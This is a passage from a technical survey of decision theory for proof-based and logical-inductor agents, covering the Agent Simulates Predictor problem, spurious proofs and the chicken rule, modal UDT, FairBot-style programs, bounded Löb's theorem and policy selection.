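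Suppose that, in the world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, the agent finds a 200-character spurious proof of "if A()=2 then U()=0" and stops at L = 200. The intended proof that action 2 pays 10 has 250 characters. Since U() can't return both 0 and 10, combining the two proofs with a few more lines gives a proof of about 500 characters that the agent does not return 2. The guard covers proofs of up to 10<sup>200</sup> characters, so the agent finds this proof and returns 2, which means the formal system has proved something false. A sound system therefore has no such spurious proof of 200 characters.

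A reader asked why the guard has to grow so fast when L+1 might be enough. Slepnev thought L+1 would probably work in practice, but said he chose the larger guard for reassurance and because it makes the agent easier to reason about. Nesov added that if one payoff proof has L characters and a rival for the same action has L+10, the difference in length is a poor reason to prefer the first. With the larger guard, the agent prefers the first only if the rival is exponentially longer. It can still go wrong if the intended proof is exponentially longer than a spurious one.

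In ASP, the guard does not help. Suppose the predictor is one-sided, like Demski's, and fills the box only if it finds a proof of at most N characters that the agent one-boxes. The agent can't rely on a transcript of its own run to show that such a proof exists, because the run includes a search through every string of up to 10<sup>L</sup> characters. So it keeps searching until it can write out the predictor's run. As in Slepnev's original model, it can then prove that one-boxing pays some amount X and two-boxing pays X + 1,000.

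Here the guard leaves the agent worse off. A proof of similar length that one-boxing gives any other payoff would contradict the transcript, and together they would prove that the agent does not one-box. Soundness rules that out, so the agent finds only the payoffs X for one-boxing and X + 1,000 for two-boxing, and it takes both boxes. The predictor proves nothing false, so it cannot prove that the agent one-boxes, the box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

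### Best payoff first

Modal UDT goes through payoffs instead of proof lengths. It asks whether each action provably leads to the best outcome, then the next best, and so on, and takes the first action for which the answer is yes:

```
for u in [1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0]:
    for a in [1, 2]:
        if provable("if A()=a then U()=u"):
            return a
return default
```

LaVictoire's agents in the two cases with PA and ZFC used this order, which protects them from spurious proofs. The definition puts no limit on proof length, so running it literally would require a halting oracle. The word "modal" refers to provability logic, a branch of modal logic with a symbol for "it is provable that". When the world is also written in this logic, a program can compute the agent's choice without searching for any proofs.

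The method starts at stage 0, where every statement counts as provable. At each later stage, a statement counts as provable if it was true at every earlier stage. After a few stages the answers stop changing, and these final answers are the true ones. The table shows this method applied to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the box if PA proves, at any length, that the agent one-boxes.

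| Stage | Agent's choice | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One-boxes | Full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | Two-boxes | Full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | Two-boxes | Empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | One-boxes | Empty | $0 |
| 4 and later | Default | Empty | $0 or $1,000 |

By stage 4, each of the eight statements the agent tries to prove has been false at some earlier stage, so the agent finds no proof and takes its default action. The box is empty either way, so the agent gets $1,000 if the default is to two-box and nothing if it is to one-box.

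The result also depends on which action the agent tries first within each payoff. Suppose it looks for proofs about two-boxing before one-boxing. If PA proved that the agent one-boxes, it would also prove "if A()=2 then U()=1,001,000", since the premise would be provably false. The agent looks for a proof of that statement first, so it would two-box. This reasoning works inside PA, so PA proves that if the agent does one-box, there is no proof of it and the box is empty. PA therefore proves "if A()=1 then U()=0". No better payoff has a proof for either action, so the agent reaches this statement at the end of its list, acts on it, and one-boxes and gets nothing.

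In ASP, as in LaVictoire's second case, the agent learns the predictor's decision in the first round, because a proof of "if A()=2 then U()=1,001,000" is available exactly when the box is full. The agent never uses a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, because whenever the box is full it has already two-boxed.

### An agent whose search order is known

In both of these designs, the programmer chooses the order and hopes that the agent behaves well. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen instead asked what any well-behaved agent must do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the first result in 2014, in *New report*. The result is an algorithm that predicts what a UDT agent will do in a predictable world, provided that the agent searches for proofs in a simple order and knows that order. It follows that such agents can guarantee the best outcome only by using the chicken rule.

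Benson-Tilsen soon replaced this with a more general result that drops the search order. The agent asks an oracle which payoffs PA proves for each action. For an action the agent might take, the oracle reports one payoff. For an action that PA proves the agent won't take, it reports every payoff, since anything follows from a false premise. One can then predict the agent as follows:

1. Suppose that the oracle reports every payoff for every action, and see what the agent would do.
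2. Replace the report for that action with its true payoff, and see what the agent would do now.
3. Continue until the agent picks some action for the second time. That is the action it really takes.

The table applies this to the world where action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10. One agent uses the chicken rule and the other does not. When the oracle reports every payoff for action 2, the agent without the rule takes action 2's payoff to be 0 and prefers action 1.

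| Oracle's report | With the chicken rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payoff for both actions | 1 | 1 |
| 5 for action 1, every payoff for action 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 for action 1, 10 for action 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent with the rule picks 1, then 2, then 2 again, so it takes action 2 and gets 10. The other agent picks 1 in the first two rows and gets 5. As in the example of the $5 and $10 bills, Löb's theorem implies that PA proves this agent won't take action 2.

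The second agent settles on action 1 before the true payoff of action 2 has made any difference, so it would make the same choice if that payoff were a million instead of 10. An agent that always gets the best payoff therefore has to apply the chicken rule to every action, taking the action if the oracle reports that it won't, and then choose the highest payoff. Benson-Tilsen proved this for agents that halt whatever the oracle reports, in worlds where a fixed table gives the payoff of each action and there are infinitely many possible payoffs. The order in which the agent applies the rule may depend only on the payoffs of the actions it has already checked.

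The prediction procedure also covers ASP, since it only requires PA to prove what each action pays. A predictor that halts has a transcript, so PA proves that one-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X + 1,000. The agent with the chicken rule picks 1, then 2, then 2 again, and takes both boxes. So every agent of this kind that does as well as possible in the simple worlds also two-boxes in ASP.

If the predictor's search is unlimited, PA may be unable to prove the payoff of any action, in which case the procedure does not apply. This is why modal UDT fell back on its default action.

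### Searching only for the favorable outcome

Suppose the programmer deletes the first round of modal UDT's search, so that the agent never looks for a proof that an action yields $1,001,000. If the box is full, the agent now finds a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and takes one box. It loses the extra $1,000 in the simple world where the box is always full, but a predictor can now prove that it will one-box.

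The prisoner's dilemma program in Critch's example, which cooperates only if it proves that its opponent will, has the same form. It is known as FairBot. In ASP, the agent and the one-sided predictor can both be FairBots:

```
def A():
    return 1 if provable("P() == 1", M) else 2

def P():
    return 1 if provable("A() == 1", N) else 2
```

Here `provable(s, M)` searches the proofs of s with up to M characters. If "A()=1 and P()=1" has a short proof, each program finds a proof of the half it is looking for and returns 1, so the statement is true. The formal system can prove this implication from the source code, so the statement has a proof by the bounded version of Löb's theorem. The predictor therefore fills the box, and the agent takes it and gets $1,000,000.

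The agent can still simulate the predictor if M is large enough, but this does no harm. The transcript of the simulation is just a longer proof that the box is full, and the agent one-boxes when it finds such a proof.

Slepnev's standard agent two-boxes against the same predictor, because it is not enough for only the predictor's search to be one-sided. The standard agent takes both boxes if it finds a proof that the box is full. If the predictor found a proof that the agent one-boxes, it would fill the box and the agent would then two-box, so a sound system contains no such proof within the predictor's reach. The standard agent acts on a payoff proof only if it finds no proof of a higher payoff. FairBot's rule has no such condition, so knowing that a proof exists is enough to predict FairBot, without showing that some other search fails.

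The agent can also search for an ordinary payoff proof and one-box if it proves "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000". A proof that the box is full becomes a proof of this statement with a few more characters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* covers the corresponding program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The Lean proofs in that paper show that this program and FairBot cooperate with each other whenever their common bound is large enough. (Lean is a program that checks proofs.)

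The agent must search for a proof of the favorable outcome. Suppose it instead looks for a proof that if it one-boxes, the box is empty, and two-boxes if it finds one. A proof that the agent two-boxes also proves this conditional, because it makes the premise false. So if there is a proof that the agent two-boxes, it two-boxes, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. This agent takes both boxes against every predictor, including one that always fills the box. An earlier paper by Critch and colleagues had said that the equivalent program in the prisoner's dilemma would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. The Lean version proves that this program defects against every opponent.

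### How long the searches must be

In Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, the limit f(k) on the length of proofs of a statement p(k) must grow faster than the logarithm of k. One reason is that a proof of p(k) must include the number k, which takes about log k digits to write. If f grew more slowly, then for large k the limit would be too small for a proof to contain even the statement p(k).

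*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves the case f(k) = k for a specific system, PA with names for the two actions. It also shows that, for every k above some threshold, the proof of p(k) guaranteed by the theorem has at most k characters.

The hard part is a step in which the system checks its own proofs. If a statement has a proof of n characters, the system must be able to prove, without too long a proof, that such a proof exists. Critch assumed that the length of this second proof grows in proportion to n. The Lean version uses about 96,000 of its 159,000 lines to prove a weaker bound, a polynomial in n of degree 16. This is enough because the argument uses the step only on proofs whose length is a power of log k. As a rough calculation, if k is a million, it has 20 binary digits, and 20<sup>16</sup> is about 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>, far more than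 k. If k is 10<sup>1000</sup>, it has 3,322 binary digits, and 3,322<sup>16</sup> is about 10<sup>56</sup>, far less than k. The polynomial is only an upper bound, so the real threshold for k may be much lower.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), a survey written for mathematicians, lists as an open problem how large k has to be before two copies of FairBot cooperate. Levine suggests starting with a weak formal system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest k that works. While checking this problem for the survey, an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

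ASP requires unequal bounds, and Critch's result for pairs of different programs allows them. The two programs cooperate whenever both bounds exceed a single threshold r, so the agent's bound may be a million or 10<sup>4,000,000</sup> times the predictor's. The predictor's proof has to mention the agent's bound, but such a number has a short description. The Lean results give all programs the same bound, so they don't cover this case.

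So the predictor may be far weaker than the agent, but it can't be arbitrarily weak. If N is below the threshold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictor finds the proof. If the predictor doesn't find it, it leaves the box empty, and the agent two-boxes for $1,000. The predictor doesn't need a transcript of the agent's run, so the agent's bound doesn't have to be far below N, unlike the cap in Demski's example.

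Levine also describes programs that simulate their opponent instead of searching for proofs. These programs occasionally act without simulating, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever. The predictor in ASP can't use this method against an agent that runs for longer than the predictor can.

### Telling a predictor from a full box

The one-sided agent doesn't check whether its choice matters. If the box is always full, the agent proves this and one-boxes, though two-boxing would pay $1,001,000. PrudentBot, another program for the prisoner's dilemma, avoids the corresponding mistake by cooperating only if it proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. In ASP, a prudent agent would one-box only if it proved both that the box is full and that the predictor would have left it empty for a program that always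 two-boxes.

| Agent | One-sided predictor | Box always full | Box always empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Highest proven payoff, long search | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| One-sided | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Prudent | $1,000 or $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The first column assumes that the predictor's bound is above the threshold. The prudent agent's entry in that column is uncertain even when the agent and the predictor have the same bound. The predictor leaves the box empty for a two-boxer because its search for a proof of one-boxing fails. To predict that the prudent agent one-boxes, the predictor has to prove, within its own bound, that this search fails.

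*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* explains why such a proof may not fit within the length limit. A program could search for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects against a copy of itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. Finding a proof would make the program cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the proof system is sound, the search therefore fails and the program defects, but no proof of at most k characters shows that it defects.

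The outcome between PrudentBot and FairBot depends on the length of the shortest proof that the system has no proof of a contradiction of up to n characters. That shortest proof needs at least n<sup>ε</sup> characters, for some ε above 0, but whether about n characters are enough is an open question. In the paper's results, both bots cooperate if the necessary proof fits within the bound, and both defect if it does not.

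The agent in ASP could easily write out the predictor's failed search, since its own bound is far larger. But the predictor also has to establish that the search fails, and it has only N characters to do so.

### When the two parties look for opposite things

A predictor might instead fill the box unless it proves that the agent two-boxes. The matching program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Until 2026 nobody had proved what happens when this program meets FairBot. The same paper proves the outcome for its formal system with a symmetry argument. The argument also applies to ASP when the agent is the one-sided program above and both parties have the same bound.

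1. **Swap the names of the two actions in any proof.** One-boxing goes with a full box as "cooperate", and two-boxing goes with an empty box as "defect". The system's axioms treat the two names alike, so the result is another valid proof of the same length.
2. **Swap the names in the agent's program.** The result is the predictor's program, which searches for the swapped statement with the same bound.
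3. **The two programs therefore do opposite things.** Either the agent one-boxes and the box is empty, or the agent two-boxes and the box is full.
4. **The first case is impossible.** The agent one-boxes only after proving that the box is full, and a sound system proves nothing false.

The agent gets $1,001,000 at every bound, and the predictor is wrong. Neither finds the proof it is looking for, so each acts on its default. This result depends on the agent and the predictor having equal bounds. An agent that simulates this predictor and copies its prediction gets only $1,000, because the predictor can then prove by Löb's theorem that the agent two-boxes.

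### Do shorter proofs give the right counterfactual?

Slepnev's shortest-first agent is based on the idea that a short payoff proof is more trustworthy than a long one. Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, conjectured something similar about counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the agent doesn't take action a, and "if A()=a then U()=u" has a proof much shorter than any proof that the agent doesn't take a. The short proof can't rely on the premise being false, because it is too short to show that. According to the conjecture, u is then the payoff the agent would have received by taking a.

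The conjecture is informal, but it gives the wrong answer in the following world, where a halting oracle checks whether PA is consistent:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 0 if inconsistent(PA) else 10
    return 5
```

The agent uses the chicken rule for action 1, so it returns 1 if PA proves that it won't. Otherwise it returns 2 if PA proves the statement X, "if A()=1 then U()=0", and returns 1 if PA does not.

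1. Suppose PA proves X and the agent returns 1 anyway. Only the chicken rule can have caused this, so PA proves that A() is not 1.
2. PA can also verify that the rule applied, so it proves that A() is 1. PA is then inconsistent, U() returns 0, and X is true.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if X is provable, then X is true".
4. By Löb's theorem PA proves X, and the agent returns 2 and gets 5.

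The proof of X is short. PA has no proof of any length that the agent won't return 1, because the chicken rule would make the proof's conclusion false. The conjecture's condition therefore holds as strongly as it can, and the conjecture implies that action 1 would have yielded 0. But PA is consistent, so on the natural reading of the world program, action 1 would have yielded 10.

Even if the conjecture were true, it would not help the agent in ASP. The agent can prove that one-boxing pays nothing by writing out the predictor's run. This proof is far shorter than the proof that the agent doesn't one-box, which would be a transcript of the agent's own run. By Garrabrant's criterion, one-boxing really would have paid nothing, which agrees with Nesov's original view that the predictor is a rock.

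## Whether a proof-based agent can tell when to stop

A capped search and a one-sided search both earn the million in ASP, but the programmer chose each design with this kind of problem in mind. Capping the search would be a general method only if the agent could choose the cap itself, stopping early when a weak predictor has to follow its reasoning and continuing when a long calculation would help. Demski, who described the capped agent, thought it very unlikely that a proof-based agent could do this. He thought an agent built on a logical inductor probably could.

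### Two proofs at one length

In the same comment on *Predictable Exploration*, Demski spelled out the argument the agent would have to find. If the agent stops now and one-boxes, the predictor will be able to prove this, and the agent will get $1,000,000. If it searches for longer, the predictor won't be able to prove what it does, and the agent will get at most $1,000. So it should stop now.

The agent has to reach this conclusion at a specific proof length. The length must be short enough for the agent to prove that the predictor could still follow the agent's run if the agent acted at once. It must also be long enough for the agent to prove that the predictor reaches no false verdict in its limited time. Otherwise the agent cannot rule out that waiting would bring it both the million and the thousand.

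The capped agent needed only the first of these proofs. It stops searching and compares payoffs at a point fixed by its code, so it never has to prove that a longer search would find nothing better. An agent that can keep searching has to rule out getting $1,001,000 by two-boxing with a full box. To do that, it must prove "if the predictor finds a proof that A()=1, then A()=1", which can be called the trust statement.

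### Why Löb's theorem delays trust

Demski attributed the difficulty to the bounded version of Löb's theorem but gave no derivation. One possible derivation starts with an agent that has no protection against spurious proofs. This agent stops as soon as it has proved that one action yields some amount u and that the other yields at most u.

Suppose this agent is in the world where action 1 pays $1,000 and action 2 pays $1,000,000, but the intended proof about action 2 has a billion characters. As with the $5 and $10 bills, Löb's theorem gives a much shorter, spurious proof of "if A()=2 then U() is at most 1,000". The agent therefore stops and gets $1,000. Its conclusion that waiting is pointless is true only because it stops. In ASP, the same kind of proof would get it the $1,000,000 if the predictor's bound is high enough, but this agent would also stop in worlds where it should continue.

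The chicken rule removes such proofs if it covers lengths well beyond those the agent has used. Löb's theorem then works against the trust statement:

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of the trust statement that is ℓ characters long.
2. If ℓ is small enough compared with the predictor's bound N, the bounded theorem yields a proof of A()=1 that is not vastly longer than ℓ.
3. This is also a proof that A() is not 2, so the chicken rule makes the agent return 2.
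4. The system has now proved something false. A sound system therefore has no such short proof of the trust statement.

So the agent can't trust the predictor until the agent's proofs are long relative to N, and by then its run may be too long for the predictor to follow. Suppose N is a billion characters and the shortest proof of the trust statement has only √N characters, about 32,000. The chicken rule has to check that no proof exists, so it must go through every string up to a length of at least 32,000 characters. The predictor in the worked example can retrace at most ten million steps, which is enough to try every string of four characters.

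### How long a proof of trust has to be

Logicians have studied a close relative of the trust statement, "this system has no proof of a contradiction up to n characters long". The shortest proof a system can give of this statement about itself grows roughly as a power of n. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, credits the lower bound of n<sup>ε</sup> characters to Harvey Friedman. For one type of proof system, the lower bound has since been raised to about n/(log n)². When n is a billion, that is roughly a million characters, ignoring constant factors.

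The agent in Demski's example has to justify trusting a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, using PA alone. The known PA proofs work by brute force, according to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), and their length is exponential in n. Pudlák conjectures that PA has no proofs whose length is polynomial in n. If so, justifying trust in the predictor takes the agent about as much computation as simulating it, and simulating it reveals the verdict.

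*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes the same problem for a skeptic who accepts only a system weaker than PA. If conjectures of this kind are correct, any proof the skeptic accepts will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. In ASP, a proof of ℓ characters would then justify trusting only predictors whose proofs are much shorter than ℓ. Such a predictor could not write out the search that led to the proof.

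The size of the obstacle depends on the predictor's extra axiom. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) considers slow consistency, a weakened version of "PA is consistent" that PA still cannot prove. For PA plus this axiom, PA has proofs whose length is only a power of n. But the agent would still need a proof short enough to find and act on while the predictor can still predict the agent.

### What a proof of Demski's claim would have to show

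Demski's argument is informal, and "very unlikely" is a judgment. Turning it into a theorem would mean closing at least three gaps.

The trust statement is weaker than a consistency statement. The agent only has to show that the predictor makes no mistake about one action, and any proof that the agent one-boxes would immediately show this. A theorem would have to show that this weaker statement also requires a long proof for every agent that guards against spurious proofs.

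The predictor also may not need a transcript. In Slepnev's model, it uses its extra axiom to prove in a few lines what a search far too long for it to run will do. If it could do the same for an agent that decides when to stop, the agent could stop much later than the limit on retracing suggests and still be predicted.

The remaining gap concerns how long the search takes. An agent that tries every string needs time exponential in ℓ, so Friedman's lower bound might be enough to exclude it when N is large. Other agents might search faster. If P equaled NP (if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), a program could find a proof of ℓ characters in time bounded by a power of ℓ. Pudlák points out that proving the conjecture about stronger systems would prove that P and NP differ, which is a famous unsolved problem. A theorem about agents that search exhaustively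 therefore looks far easier to prove than one about all proof-based agents.

### Trust without proof

Because a logical inductor works with probabilities, it can come to rely on a predictor without proving that the predictor is sound. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe the inductor as a market in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day, every statement has a price between $0 and $1, and a share pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time from making unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

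This condition makes the inductor learn to trust stronger systems. Let S be any consistent system whose axioms a program can list, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. For each day n, the statement "S has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer" is true and easy to write down, and PA can eventually prove it by checking every string up to that length. If the prices of these statements stayed low, a trader could buy shares whenever they were cheap and wait for them to pay. So the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows. An inductor based on PA therefore comes to assign a probability near 1 that ZFC has no contradiction within f(n) symbols, even when f(n) is far longer than any proof it has had time to check.

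Garrabrant and colleagues note that this result alone is unimpressive, since an algorithm that assumed every system was consistent until refuted would also achieve it. But given a sequence of inconsistent systems that a program can generate quickly, their inductor learns to assign them a low probability of consistency, even when the shortest contradictions are very long. The probability it assigns to PA being consistent in general converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

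Löb's theorem doesn't block this kind of trust, because the inductor never proves the trust statement. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) draw the same contrast for agents that must trust their own successors. Agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion run into serious trouble with Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong observed that agents reasoning with probabilities avoid this obstacle, and the paper sketches positive results for some of them.

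Demski argues that for logical inductors, computing power and strong axioms amount to a single advantage, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger systems. He therefore expected a period in which an inductor already trusts the predictor but cannot yet simulate it. The supporting theorems don't show that such a period exists for any particular predictor. They describe only what happens as n grows without limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues say their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor.

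### An early state chooses the policy

An inductor that runs for as long as it can and then picks the action with the higher expected payoff does not solve ASP, because it uses everything it has computed, including the prediction. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists this as one of its two obstacles.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), by the LessWrong user Diffractor, describes the failure in a repeated version of the problem. The predictor puts $1,000,000 times the probability it assigns to one-boxing into the opaque box. The agent occasionally acts at random to gather evidence about both actions. The predictor is too weak to foresee these rare random actions, so one-boxing on them doesn't increase the amount in the box. The agent learns that two-boxing always pays $1,000 more. As it two-boxes more and more often, the predictor puts less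 in the box, and the agent ends up with $1,000 a round.

Policy selection avoids this by choosing a policy on an early day f(n) and applying it to the inductor's beliefs on day n. Suppose n is a million, the predictor runs the same kind of inductor to day 1,000, and f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, about 20.

On day 20, the inductor cannot work out what the predictor will believe on day 1,000. But it can expect the predictor to know which policy the agent chose, because the predictor has time to repeat the first 20 days. The inductor therefore expects the box to be full if the agent chooses a policy that one-boxes, so the agent chooses one. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns at least 95% probability to one-boxing, the best policy one-boxes slightly more than 95% of the time. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to that probability, the best policy always one-boxes.

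A real inductor would have no sensible beliefs after 20 days, so the argument is about the case where all these numbers are large. The number n may also be too long for an early inductor to have reliable beliefs about statements that contain it. Demski's agent therefore estimates how well each policy does in a typical problem whose policy is chosen on that day, and the policy itself takes the actual n into account.

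Now suppose the predictor stops on day 10. By day 20 the agent's inductor can already have found the verdict, so the agent chooses a policy of two-boxing, and the predictor can't repeat the 20 days of computation either. For the agent to win, f(n) has to be well below the predictor's stopping point, just as the cap on a proof search had to be. Unlike the cap, an early f(n) still lets the agent finish a long calculation later.

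### Who sets the cutoff

A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* argued for choosing early because an early decision can be to put the matter off, whereas a late decision cannot be moved earlier. Replying to Chris_Leong (2018) in *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, Taylor similarly recommended committing to a policy early enough that even predictors with little computing power will know of it. Demski wanted decisions made at the earliest stage where they can be made sensibly, but said it was not clear what "sensibly" should mean.

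Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like ASP at the start and decide what to do as soon as it detects one. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognize them. Paul Christiano thought policy selection sounded very close to UDT2, a version of UDT in which the agent decides how long to think before settling on a policy. Demski answered that policy selection is precisely defined, unlike UDT2, and that f sets how much the agent ignores.

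Demski later noted that the two are not so different, because an early state can choose the policy of waiting. For this to work, the early state must at least know how poor its beliefs are. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs, so the early state might commit itself because of a mistake.

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on these questions, called the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable". On his account, an early state is chaotic because it has taken in too little information, and a late one is compromised because it has taken in too much. To know where to stop, an agent would already have to know which information it wanted to use, and it could learn that only by thinking, unless it was lucky in its starting beliefs. Soto argues more generally in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs determines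 when its actions should depend on what it learns later.

Demski suggested looking for a way to respect human intuitions about what to ignore. The choice of f bothered him more than an ordinary free parameter would. If a larger value were always better, each agent could use the largest its resources allowed. But an f that grows too slowly makes the agent worse off, so he considered a theory of rational choice that leaves f open to be incomplete. Kosoy was not convinced that an arbitrary cutoff is needed, and thought there might be a good solution in which the agent chooses any finite cutoff as it goes along.

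One commenter on Soto's post proposed an agent with no cutoff that ignores observations but never the results of calculations. Such an agent has no reason to avoid thinking, but the commenter accepted that it would lose some value. In ASP it would not get the million. Soto doubted that agents could always tell observations from the results of calculations, and saw no guarantee that others wouldn't exploit an agent that relied on the distinction.

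Demski also sketched an agent that learns through practice when to stop. It spends the first part of its thinking time on smaller, randomly chosen problems of the same general kind, trying to do well on each one separately. Over many of these problems, it can learn that deciding early gives better results when a weaker program is trying to predict it. It then applies this lesson to the real problem, even if it meets the predictor only once. Demski admitted that the agent might learn this too late, and that its best option would then probably be to two-box.

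Asymptotic decision theory, the subject of Diffractor's post, solves the repeated version of ASP without an early state. The programmer supplies a finite list of functions called embedders, each a guess at how the payoff depends on the program the agent runs. The agent discards those that give the wrong payoff for its own program. It then picks the remaining embedder that allows the highest payoff and does what would be best if that embedder were correct. In ASP, the correct embedder uses the same program as both the one that acts and the one the predictor examines, so it gives "always one-box" a payoff of $1,000,000. If the agent learns to use this embedder, it one-boxes.

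The arbitrary choice is now the list instead of the cutoff. If the list were infinite, the agent could keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because there would always be some embedder under which the next press is worthwhile. Diffractor also found a counterexample to an optimality theorem in the original paper on the theory, and could neither prove nor disprove a replacement. A commenter proposed adding an early stage with less computing power to handle a different problem, but conceded that there is no canonical way to choose how much less.

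### What would settle the question

A theorem could settle the matter for proof-based agents by showing that, once N is large enough, no stopping length is both early enough and late enough for any agent that guards against spurious proofs. An agent that found a stopping length that works would refute Demski's claim. It would have to work from the world's source code alone, without being told the predictor's limit, and earn $1,000,000 in ASP across a wide range of limits. It would also have to take $1,001,000 when the opaque box is always full, and $1,000,000 in the world where the better action takes a billion-character proof. It is easy to write agents that pass only one or two of these tests. A program that always returns 1 passes the first, and Slepnev's original agent, with a high enough bound, passes the other two.

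## Problems in which stopping early is not enough

Demski expected an agent that reasons with probabilities to handle ASP better than one that needs proofs. Alex Mennen posted an algorithm of this kind on LessWrong. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including the statement that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and estimates the payoff of each action. The agent can also commit to an action partway through its computation. If it commits to one-boxing early enough, the predictor can simulate the agent up to that point. The rest of the computation may be far too long to simulate, but the predictor only has to prove that nothing in it changes the choice.

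A commenter asked for a proof that the algorithm one-boxes even if it considers the predictor's axioms probably consistent, because the agent might treat two-boxing as evidence that they are inconsistent. For example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the axioms are inconsistent. If they are, it would two-box, and the predictor would find a false proof of one-boxing and fill the box. Suppose also that if the axioms are consistent, the agent two-boxes only one time in a million. Given that it two-boxes, the axioms are then inconsistent with a probability of about 99.99%, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is about $1,000,900. One-boxing pays at most $1,000,000, so the agent takes both boxes. Mennen had raised the same concern when presenting the algorithm, and had no proof that the algorithm avoids this problem.

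### When the agent must output the simulation

Another challenge was aimed at every version of UDT that relies on stopping before the agent thinks too much. The challenger proposed changing ASP so that the agent gets nothing unless it also outputs a full simulation of the predictor. The agent's output is then a long string followed by its choice of boxes:

```
def U():
    simulation, choice = A()
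    if simulation != transcript(P):
        return 0
    box2 = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if choice == 1 else 1000 + box2
```

With the same numbers as for Demski's capped agent, the predictor's billion-step run has a transcript of 100 billion characters. An agent that stops after a million steps can't write out the transcript, so it gets nothing whichever boxes it chooses. The program that always returns 1 also gets nothing.

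No other cap would get the agent the million either. The predictor can retrace a run of at most ten million steps, but writing the transcript takes at least 100 billion. An agent whose cap is high enough for it to write the transcript also learns the verdict and takes both boxes, which gets it $1,000. In this problem, the uncapped agent does better than the capped one.

The million is still available to a program that chooses first and simulates afterwards:

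```
def A():
    choice = 1
    return transcript(P), choice
```

The predictor can prove, without running this program, that it one-boxes. The first line fixes the choice, and the program is sure to finish because the predictor's code limits the predictor to a billion steps.

Mennen's first reply was that the agent could do the same. It could commit to one-boxing and then finish simulating the predictor.

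The challenger asked when the agent would get a chance to commit. An action is now a complete output, consisting of a simulation and a choice. To prove that an action yields more than zero, the agent must first prove that the action's simulation is correct. Until then, it knows of no action that yields more than zero, so it has no reason to commit to one.

Mennen agreed that the algorithm would need to be modified. The agent would have to look for ways to split its output into pieces, consider choosing each piece separately, and adopt the split with the highest expected payoff. It would also need a heuristic for which splits to consider and how much computation to spend on each. It would have to do all this early enough for the predictor to follow. An output of 100 billion characters can be cut in two at about 100 billion places, and an agent that has to decide within a few million steps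 can't try them all. Only a cut that separates the choice from the whole simulation is useful here.

Once the agent has found that cut, its decision is easy if it reasons with probabilities. Let q be the probability that it will later output the correct simulation. Committing to one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, because the predictor can foresee it, and committing to two-boxing is worth q × $1,000. One-boxing is better for any q above zero, provided q is the same for both choices.

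This is harder for a proof-based agent because it needs a proof that its later output will be correct. Mennen noted that this raises problems of self-trust. The agent could avoid them by delegating the simulation to a subroutine that is easier to analyze than the agent itself, such as `transcript(P)` in the program above. Mennen was not alarmed that this would require further changes, since the algorithm was meant to be minimal and to behave correctly for good reasons, not to be fully general.

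The same requirement makes running-time reasoning fail in the limited predictor problem, where the predictor runs the agent for up to N steps. Suppose the agent finishes within the limit, in t steps. The predictor needs more than t steps to run it and return a verdict, so the transcript of that run has more than t characters, which the agent can't write in t steps. Any agent that outputs the right simulation must therefore exceed the limit, and the predictor then leaves the box empty, so no program can earn the million.

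In ASP itself, a one-sided agent, which one-boxes if it proves that the box is full, can satisfy the new requirement without stopping early. A subroutine writes the simulation but doesn't affect the choice, which a separate search determines. The argument from Löb's theorem therefore still applies, and the predictor fills the box.

### When the simulation is the key

In the challenger's second variant, the agent receives an encrypted description of the problem. The decryption key is a transcript of a simulation of the predictor, written in some standard form. Before decrypting the description, the agent knows only that it contains the rules.

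Suppose the rules are those of ASP and the encryption is secure. An agent with a cap of a million steps can't find the key, so it proves nothing about its payoffs and takes its default action. If the default is to two-box, the predictor can retrace this and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent that uses its full quadrillion steps can decrypt the rules, but by then it also has the predictor's verdict, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000 too.

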